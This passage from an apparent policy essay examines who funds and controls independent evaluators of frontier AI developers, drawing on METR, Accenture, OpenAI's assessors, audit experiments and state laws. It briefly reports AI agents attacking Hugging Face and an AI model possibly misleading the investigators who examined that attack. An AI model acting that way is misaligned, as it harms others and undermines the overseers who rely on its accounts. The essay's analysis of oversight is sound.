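METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

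These rights were hard to negotiate. In early October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text.

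In any single report, a developer's control over publication is probably more dangerous than its payment. A developer with the right to approve the text can remove the worst finding, even if it pays nothing. If it pays but cannot edit the report, it can only hope that the evaluator will be lenient. Redactions give developers a weaker form of control over the text. Companies have secrets to protect, but the details of a safeguard may be both a trade secret and the evidence that it doesn't work. METR's right to dispute a redaction in public helps, because readers at least learn that something is missing and that the evaluator thinks it matters.

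Measures against leaks can also make evaluators more dependent on a client. Reuters reported that one proposal would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. That seems reasonable for individual employees, but if the restriction applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would have only one frontier developer as a client and could hardly afford to lose it.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

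The best experiment on paid auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order had required many polluting plants there to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two roughly equal groups. One group kept the old rules, and the researchers made several changes at once for the other.

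| Under the old rules | Under the new rules | What the change made harder |
|---|---|---|
| The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned auditors at random | Hiring a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one |
| The plant paid | A central pool paid | Rewarding a favourable report |
| The two sides negotiated the fee | The fee was fixed | Paying too little for proper measurements |
| Nobody routinely repeated the measurements | Independent technicians repeated a random sample, known as back-checks | Inventing a reading without getting caught |

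In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

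The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pollution varied between plants. That average is modest, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Better audits are useful only if someone acts on them, and here the plants themselves seem to have responded once the regulator could see what they were emitting.

The experiment strongly supports the combined reform, but it cannot isolate the effect of who paid. An auditor who expects someone to repeat a measurement has a reason to be honest even if the plant pays the fee, and an auditor the plant cannot dismiss has less to fear from it. The fixed fee may also have helped by covering the cost of doing the work properly. Isolating the effect of payment would have required another group of plants that still chose their auditors and negotiated fees, without back-checks, but whose auditors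 received the money from the pool.

Back-checks would also be harder to apply to AI. A technician can measure the same chimney again, but no instrument measures whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about a model's behaviour outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, added that tests become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. A second team could rerun the 200 attempts to get past the safeguards and confirm that six succeeded, but it could not prove that "a serious weakness" was the right description.

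### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings are a closer match in that they involve judgement as well as measurement. A rating agency assesses how likely a company is to repay its bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. American agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

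*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to compare the agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or the bond was of lower quality.

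This comparison comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment. S&P did not start random assignment or back-checks in 1974, and a change in the economy should have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. But S&P decided when to switch, and it may have changed other practices around the same time. The higher ratings may also be no less accurate, since a company that pays for its rating may give the agency more information. But extra information is a weaker explanation for why ratings rose only on the bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest.

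Neither study involves AI. Together they make it likely that who hires and pays an evaluator affects what it reports, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from them. Frontier AI has far fewer companies than either market, which could make the problem worse because an evaluator that loses one client has few others to turn to. But journalists and researchers examine these companies much more closely than anyone examined dye factories in Gujarat, which could make a false report riskier.

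### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Six days later Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Its evaluators will be embedded, meaning that they will work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work of testing Anthropic's safeguards, assessing whether its models behave as intended, and deliberately trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming).

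Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Together that would average at least $400 million a year, near the top of Curl's range for an entire international body to enforce AI standards. These figures are expected investments rather than fees, so they don't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work. Accenture's investment gives it some reason to be strict. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture may want to sell evaluations to other developers, who would gain little from hiring a firm that nobody trusts.

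Anthropic's existing business with Accenture is a greater concern than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint group to help businesses use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on it (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture might have to explain to its own customers why it had recommended the model, and it could lose money even if Anthropic didn't retaliate.

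Anthropic will fund Accenture's work itself because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but says long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times reported. It had proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Pooled funding would replace Anthropic's fee, but Accenture would still sell Claude to its clients, so a fund that wanted an independent evaluator would have to choose another firm or require Accenture to give up that business.

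### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, but it is harder to establish who pays them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Who pays its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Unclear |
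| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear |
| METR | Misbehaviour during one very large training run, and the systems that monitor models | Presumably METR, from its own funds |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Unclear |

METR's policy of taking no money from AI companies implies that its donors pay for the work. OpenAI will give Apollo the tools and computing it needs for its tests, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI. This support is worth money, but it does not show who pays the six people Apollo is sending for four months. Goodfire will use its own platform, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It is therefore plausible, though not established,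 that OpenAI is paying Goodfire. OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose conflicts of interest, and the most obvious thing to disclose is who pays them.

The agreements give OpenAI a good deal of influence regardless of who pays. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow scopes. She added that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would probably make an employee with bad news hesitate to share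 it.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, argued that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have an employee's access, instead of being hired for a specific job. His dismissal may have biased him, but he knew the work from serving as OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators.

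Apollo has better terms on publication than on access to staff. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule is a reasonable compromise for documents and test results, which Apollo can check for itself, but it is much weaker for a claim that managers ignored a warning, because conversations may be the only evidence.

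### Free computing for an investigation of the donor

Evaluators can also depend on a developer for things other than money. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated what the agents had done and took no fee. But OpenAI gave it the roughly $400,000 of computing credits it used, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

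METR could hardly have done the investigation without an AI model. A person who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 items would need about 29 working weeks, while the investigation took six days and METR had planned for two. The credits don't look much like a reward, because METR used them up in the investigation and could not keep them as profit. If OpenAI would have provided the credits whatever METR found, they gave METR little reason to favor OpenAI.

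The credits gave OpenAI a possible means of control. An investigation that runs to three times its planned length needs more credits than expected, and the company under investigation decides whether to provide them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this power. An evaluator could still protect itself by agreeing on a generous amount before the work starts, with a right to more if the evidence requires it. An independent reserve could also cover the cost, and $400,000 is small compared with the budgets that Anthropic and Accenture have announced.

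A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Paying for the credits would not have solved this problem. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. That frankness counts in METR's favour, since an evaluator trying to please OpenAI or make itself look good would not have used the word. METR might have reduced the risk by checking a sample of the records with another company's model, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending confidential files to a rival. A freely available model running on OpenAI's machines might have been acceptable to both METR and OpenAI.

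### The researchers' conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, published a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, their minimum conditions were that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and that the evaluator should have no other significant business with them and accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

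| Evaluator | Free of ownership or control by a frontier developer? | Free of other significant business with one? | Free of payment that depends on findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Yes | No | Apparently |
| METR | Yes | Apparently | Apparently |
| Apollo Research | Apparently | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire | Mostly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce | Apparently | Unclear | Unclear |

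Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business, and would fail it even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation. Goodfire's case is more complicated. Anthropic invested in its 2025 funding round, so a frontier developer has owned a small part of it, though not the developer that Goodfire is now assessing. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to Mowshowitz. The refusal is a sign of independence, but owners who might later sell to OpenAI have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

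METR does best on the three conditions, and its free computing credits probably don't violate them. The researchers' wording covers any kind of reward, which would include computing, but only if the reward depends on the findings. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The conditions don't cover personal ties or the sources of an evaluator's donations.

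The conditions also allow a developer to pay its evaluator directly, provided that the fee is the same whatever the evaluator finds. This is sensible as a minimum, because a ban on direct payment would leave some evaluators with no income until somebody set up a fund. But both sides may still understand that renewal depends on a favourable report, even though no contract would include that term. The conditions would have allowed much of what went wrong in Gujarat, where plants could hire someone else the next year. A fourth condition, barring developers from replacing an evaluator because of its findings, would solve most of this problem.

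### The case for letting developers pay

A developer can arrange an evaluation quickly if it pays the evaluator itself. Anthropic named Accenture within a week of promising to admit evaluators, while a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2026 gives the state until January 2028 to certify its verifiers. If models are improving quickly, an imperfect examination this year may prevent more harm than an independent one in two years. This argument is weaker if a flattering report makes people more confident than they would be with no report, as the audits in Gujarat may have done.

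Developers can also afford the experts that evaluators need. Researchers who understand frontier models can earn high salaries at the companies that build them, and few donors or public agencies could match those salaries for long. The developer may also know better than an outside funder which tests are worth paying for. Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, which a small research group might not. However, a developer that knows where its models are weakest can also steer an evaluator away from those areas, so it should help suggest tests but not have the final say.

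Reputation gives a paid evaluator a reason to be honest. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from each of ten clients. A harsh report would certainly lose it one client, and so $10 million. A falsely favourable report would lose it all ten clients if anyone exposed it. Honesty is then the better business decision whenever

probability of exposure × $100 million > $10 million

that is, whenever the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. With only two clients, the evaluator would risk $20 million to protect $10 million, and honesty would pay only if the chance of exposure were above 50 per cent. Frontier AI has few developers, so it is closer to the second case. Reputation also does little about findings that are merely kind, because nobody can expose a phrase as false if it was defensible when the evaluator wrote it.

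Fixed fees and long contracts can reduce the pressure further. A developer could deposit $50 million with a third party, which would pay the evaluator $10 million a year for five years whatever its reports contained. The developer could end the contract only if an independent arbitrator agreed that the evaluator had broken its terms, for example by leaking code. The contract would bar the evaluator from other business with the developer and guarantee its right to publish. The pressure would return in the fifth year, when the evaluator began to hope for renewal. A ban on renewal would prevent this, but the developer would then lose an evaluator with five years' experience of its systems.

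Such a contract would still let the developer choose a lenient evaluator at the start. The independent board committees that companies promised in the White House accord could instead hire the evaluators and decide whether to replace them, so that managers could no longer reward a favorable report. But committee members would still be directors with a duty to shareholders, and a damaging report just before a public share offering would test their independence as much as the evaluator's.

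## Pooled industry funds and donations

Developers could pay into a pooled fund held by a separate body that chooses and pays the evaluators, so that neither the developers' managers nor their directors do the hiring. Some evaluators instead refuse the companies' money and depend on donors, who may have their own interests.

### How a pooled fund works

Suppose five developers pay a total of $100 million a year into a fund. The largest pays $40 million and the others pay $15 million each. An independent nonprofit holds the money and keeps a list of qualified evaluators. When the largest developer finishes a new model, the nonprofit picks an evaluator at random from the list to test whether the model could help users with a biological weapon. The nonprofit pays the evaluator a fixed fee of $10 million, and the evaluator publishes its findings.

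| Step | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A formula sets each company's contribution | A company can't pay less after a harsh report | The fund depends most on its largest contributors |
| An independent nonprofit holds the money | Evaluators don't negotiate fees with the company they examine | The nonprofit may fear losing a contributor |
| Rules determine which evaluators qualify | An evaluator can't own shares in the company or sell it other services | Whoever writes the rules can keep strict evaluators out |
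| The nonprofit assigns evaluators at random | A company can't look for a lenient evaluator | A company may refuse to admit the one it gets |
| The fund pays a fixed fee | Pay doesn't depend on the findings | Evaluators may hope for a job at the company later |
| The evaluator publishes without approval | A company can't delete the worst finding | A company can still ask for redactions to protect secrets |

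The fund would achieve much less without the assignment step, because a developer that still picked its evaluator could replace a strict one. The reformed audits in Gujarat also combined random assignment with payment from a central pool.

A fixed fee also has to cover a proper test, whose cost can be hard to predict. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluation team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. The fund should probably pay such expenses separately, because an evaluator with a fixed budget would otherwise profit from running a weaker test. Some evaluators also told Axios that outsiders should test models during training, not just before release. That would require a team on site for months, which a fee for each release would not cover.

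### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to an "AI Assessment Fund", which would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie both work at organisations that campaign or do research on AI risk. Top companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe about $10 million to $50 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what a large American company pays its financial auditors.

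Those figures are already out of date. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), and 0.05 per cent of that is $110 million. But the $220 billion also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud capacity. If half of it went on general-purpose AI, Amazon would owe $55 million. Even that may be too high, because the formula covers only developing AI, and Amazon rents many of its chips to customers who use them for something else.

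Under this formula, a developer that rents all its computing would also owe the fund almost nothing, because it has little capital spending of its own. The owner of the data centre would instead owe a contribution for models it did not build. Counting rent as well would fix this. A developer that paid $20 billion a year in rent would then owe $10 million, and the owner could deduct the cost of the rented capacity from its own capital spending.

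An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. To qualify, assessors would need strong security and a record of testing AI systems by attacking them. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating any assessor that works with a single company, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation limits friendships and dependence, but each new team has to learn the company's systems. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. However, a voluntary fund has few sanctions, and expelling a company would free it from outside assessment, which the company may want.

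Funding could start with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already has an AI Safety Fund. Companies and philanthropists both contribute to the fund, and an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially managed it independently. This precedent shows that rival developers will contribute to a shared fund that someone else manages. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to expand it, which suggests that it does not yet do the harder job of assigning assessors to the companies that finance it. They also describe independent management as only the initial model, so a new fund's founding contract should prevent contributors from taking over its administration later.

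An older precedent comes from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person. The association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. It also insured the boilers, so its members presumably lost money if an inspector missed a fault. Contributors to an AI fund would not automatically lose anything if an assessor missed a dangerous ability in a rival's model. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that accept credible assessments, but they acknowledge that catastrophic AI risks are difficult to insure.

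### Proposals from developers and evaluators

Anthropic (2026) made similar suggestions in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. It wants a law that makes large frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The law would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Four of its proposals concern the evaluators' independence:

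- Governments would fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators did not depend financially on any one developer. A common industry fund is one option.
- Evaluators would certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment.
- Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their published reasoning.
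- Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

The last two proposals, random assignment and ratings, complement each other. If 40 per cent of evaluators are lenient, as in the earlier example, random assignment gives a developer a 40 per cent chance of getting a lenient one each year, much lower than the 92 per cent chance it could reach in five years by replacing strict evaluators. If ratings also removed half of the lenient evaluators from the list, the chance would fall to 25 per cent. But an agency could rate evaluators badly because their findings embarrassed a company the government wanted to succeed. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each rating would make this easier to spot.

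Anthropic's framework would require a developer to engage an evaluator, but it leaves ratings and random assignment as safeguards that agencies "could" introduce. Until they did, the developer would choose its own evaluator. The framework also has no contribution formula or budget. In the meantime, Anthropic has its own contract with Accenture. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set a stricter standard, under which evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially.

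OpenAI has concentrated on how assessors should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published seven principles in September, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* included rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but no section on who should fund the work. According to Reuters, METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. An evaluator would need all of these even with perfectly independent funding.

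Somebody would also have to check the evaluators' work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage suggests a body modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. Such a body could pay more than government does, impose fines and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A pooled fund could stop hiring a careless evaluator, but a developer could still hire the same firm privately.

Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only three organisations can test for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest because it sells other services to the developer, only two remain in the draw. The developer can prepare for both, and neither is easy to replace. Assigning an evaluator for three years at a time would at least let it learn the developer's systems before the next draw.

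### How a voluntary fund could fail

Few companies would leave a fund to save 0.05 per cent of their capital spending. They would be more likely to leave after a harsh report. If the largest developer in the example withdrew its $40 million, the evaluator that wrote the report would keep its fee, but the nonprofit would have to cut two-fifths of its work, including evaluations of the other four companies. To avoid this, its managers might keep the strictest evaluators off the list. That would recreate, in a weaker form, the conflict of interest the fund was supposed to remove.

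It would help to require each company to deposit two years' contributions when it joined. The fund would then hold $80 million from the largest developer. Joining would still be voluntary, but if that developer left, the fund could continue its work while it looked for other money. The deposit would not give evaluators access to a company after it had left, but the contract could require the company to admit them during a two-year notice period.

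Contributors could also dominate the fund from inside. Developers are rivals, but they all benefit from cheap tests and mild standards, and each has a reason to want the strictest evaluators assigned to a competitor. Companies should therefore have no part in assigning evaluators and hold at most a minority of board seats. They could still advise on security and testing methods, which they understand better than most outsiders. Voting in proportion to contributions would be the worst arrangement, because the largest developer in the example would need only one ally to control the fund.

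Competition law is a further difficulty because it restricts agreements between rivals. Five developers that jointly set evaluators' fees could look like buyers conspiring to keep prices down, and a list of approved evaluators could look like a boycott of the rest. The contribution formula would also require companies to report their spending, which their competitors should not see. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help with these concerns. It could collect the figures in confidence and itself set the fees and choose the approved evaluators. A law that expressly permitted the arrangement would be safer.

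The hardest case is a developer that stays in the fund but won't admit the evaluator it has been assigned. This is a realistic worry. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of its assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Some right of refusal is reasonable, since an evaluator may have poor security or a team member who is about to join a competitor. But suppose the developer knows which evaluators are lenient and can refuse without giving a reason. Its chance of getting a lenient one is then

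1 − 0.6<sup>*r* + 1</sup>

where *r* is the number of refusals it may make. With no refusals the chance is 40 per cent, with one it is 64 per cent, and with two it is 78 per cent. Two free refusals would therefore undo most of the benefit of random assignment.

The fund could require a written reason for each refusal, let an arbitrator decide whether it was valid, and publish the result. A developer could still ignore the arbitrator and keep evaluators out. One option in Anthropic's framework would let a government agency act when an evaluator lacked the time or access for a proper evaluation. The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models, which no fund could do by itself.

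### Evaluators that depend on donors

METR avoids the need for a fund by taking no money from AI companies, and it now also refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its earlier policy on such gifts seems to have been looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described limiting them to half of METR's funding, excluding senior decision-makers at the companies. METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests.

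METR's supporters include foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, which raises money for large charitable projects. It also receives public money from Britain's AI Security Institute and through a small contract with the European AI Office.

METR received $13.6 million in 2024. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million made over six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles that figure to get an annual rate of $142 million, but donors may not give as much in the next six months. Commitments also don't always arrive as income in the year they are announced. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in October 2024, more than METR received in that whole year, so some of the money must have come later.

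The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage co-founded after seven years at OpenAI, also relies on donations. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026. Its goal was $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year, and at that rate $7.5 million would fund all 14 staff for about 14 months.

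| | METR | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Assesses models and developers | Develops and promotes standards for audits |
| Gifts from frontier developers' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them from non-executives |
| Free use of models | Accepts it | Five AI companies have offered it |
| Some named donors | Audacious Project, Pew, Packard, Schmidt Sciences | Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving |

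AVERI's looser rule on gifts is easier to defend because the organisation does not plan to audit companies as a business, though it has pilot projects. Employees who donate may want tougher scrutiny of their employers, as Brundage suggested to Kahn, but they may also own shares whose value depends on how strict the standards become. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance and writes standards, so it could benefit from more audits. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding, but that is a weak limit because losing even 45 per cent of its budget would put an organisation in serious trouble.

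### Donors with a stake in the industry

An organisation that refuses money from developers can still have ties to them. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, indirectly helped to support METR, with the money passing through the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

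Moskovitz's reply addresses the charge that he would profit personally, but a foundation can also have an interest in a company's success. Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a harsh report lowered that valuation by 5 per cent, a holding of that size would lose nearly $390 million, more than five times METR's new commitments. A donor could therefore have a reason to prefer a favourable report, though this does not show that any donor asked for one or that METR wrote one.

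METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it refers to "many others" and includes pooled funds, which may have donors of their own. METR says it generally addresses concerns about bias by trying to remove conflicts of interest and disclosing any that remain in the relevant report. This is reasonable, but readers can judge an indirect tie only if they know who finances the intermediaries. METR could publish the size of its largest gifts and ask the donors who made them whether they own shares in a frontier developer.

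Ties between people are harder to avoid. One critic of METR's funding pointed out that Daniela Amodei, whose brother runs Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Excluding everyone with such a background would exclude many of the people who know how to examine these systems. A narrower rule would bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they examine and from taking a job there for a year or two afterwards. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually can't sell their shares for some time, so some experts would have to wait to do this work or give up a lot of money.

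Donors may also struggle to finance evaluation on the scale developers now want. At AVERI's cost per person, $71 million would employ about 75 people for two years. That could support several strong research teams, but Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year on average. Hiring is also a constraint. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

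Donors can also stop giving when their commitments end. A fall in AI share prices might leave all those who made their money in technology with less to give, and developers under financial pressure might then be tempted to cut their own safety work. Long commitments and a reserve would give an evaluator time to find other support, but would not change who pays. When METR examines Anthropic without charge, charities and their donors pay to check a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which is the opposite of the polluter-pays principle.

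Donations are better suited to work that no developer would commission, such as an urgent investigation or a new kind of test. Koivula and Tlaie would accept them in their pooled fund alongside the companies' contributions. If philanthropists provided $20 million of a $100 million fund and companies the rest, the nonprofit could reserve the donations for investigations it started itself. If a company then left, the nonprofit might have to run fewer routine evaluations, but it would still have money to investigate why the company had left.

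## Regulatory fees, public budgets and audits required by law

A developer can leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report, but it can avoid a law only by giving up the market where the law applies. Legislators can make each developer buy an audit, as Illinois has done. They can instead create a regulator that checks compliance and charges the industry for it, as the United States does with nuclear power stations. Or they can fund public evaluators from taxes, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute.

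| | Developer buys an audit | Regulator charges fees | Taxpayers fund the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The regulator | The regulator |
| What a developer can do after a harsh report | Hire someone else next year | Lobby for lower fees or weaker powers | Lobby for a smaller budget |
| What could interrupt the money | Repeal of the law | A successful lawsuit, or companies leaving the industry | The next government budget |
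| Burden on a small developer | Heavy, because much of an audit's cost is fixed | Depends on the formula | None directly |

Audit costs fall more heavily on small firms when each developer pays for its own. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, and two developers have revenues of $20 billion and $600 million. If each buys its own audit, the large developer spends 0.01 per cent of its revenue and the small one 0.33 per cent. If a regulator audits both and divides the $4 million in proportion to revenue, the large developer owes $3.88 million and the small one about $117,000. The large developer would then pay for most of its rival's audit, which it might reasonably resent. If taxpayers pay, both developers save $2 million, although the large one could easily have afforded its audit.

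### Illinois orders an audit that the developer buys

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and it went further by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

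The audit requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company can't avoid an audit by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But a well-funded laboratory with little revenue is exempt, however dangerous its model. The threshold also creates a sudden cost for a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million, since a $2 million audit would take 0.4 per cent of that revenue.

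Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor. It "may compensate" the auditor but cannot make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, a phrase the law's definitions don't explain. If it means only shares and similar investments, Anthropic could not hire Goodfire, in which it has invested, but could perhaps hire Accenture. If it also covers commercial partnerships, Anthropic probably could not hire Accenture either, because Accenture has a large business helping companies use Claude.

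The audit clause sets no minimum fee and does not require developers to rotate auditors. It also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor that criticised it, so the bias that direct payment can cause remains. The law does make a replacement easier to notice, because readers can see when one firm's critical report is followed the next year by another firm's favourable one. The auditor's report must name the people who worked on it, describe their methods and conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a copy.

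The developer can redact the published copy to protect trade secrets and security, though it must describe and justify what it removes. State officials also receive a redacted copy. The auditor sees more, because the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Illinois therefore relies heavily on the judgement of an auditor chosen by the developer.

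The audit is also narrower than a safety evaluation. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework, and how well its internal controls work, but does not have to test a model. A developer could receive a clean report by following a weak framework.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. A developer that skipped a $2 million audit could save money even after paying the largest first fine. If a proper audit cost $10 million, even the higher penalty would be cheaper. A company worth billions would probably still comply to avoid a public dispute with the state, but the fine gives it little additional reason to do so.

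### California and New York charge for different things

California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to buy an audit. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations" that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risk. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it. Conflicts of interest are among the grounds the agency must consider.

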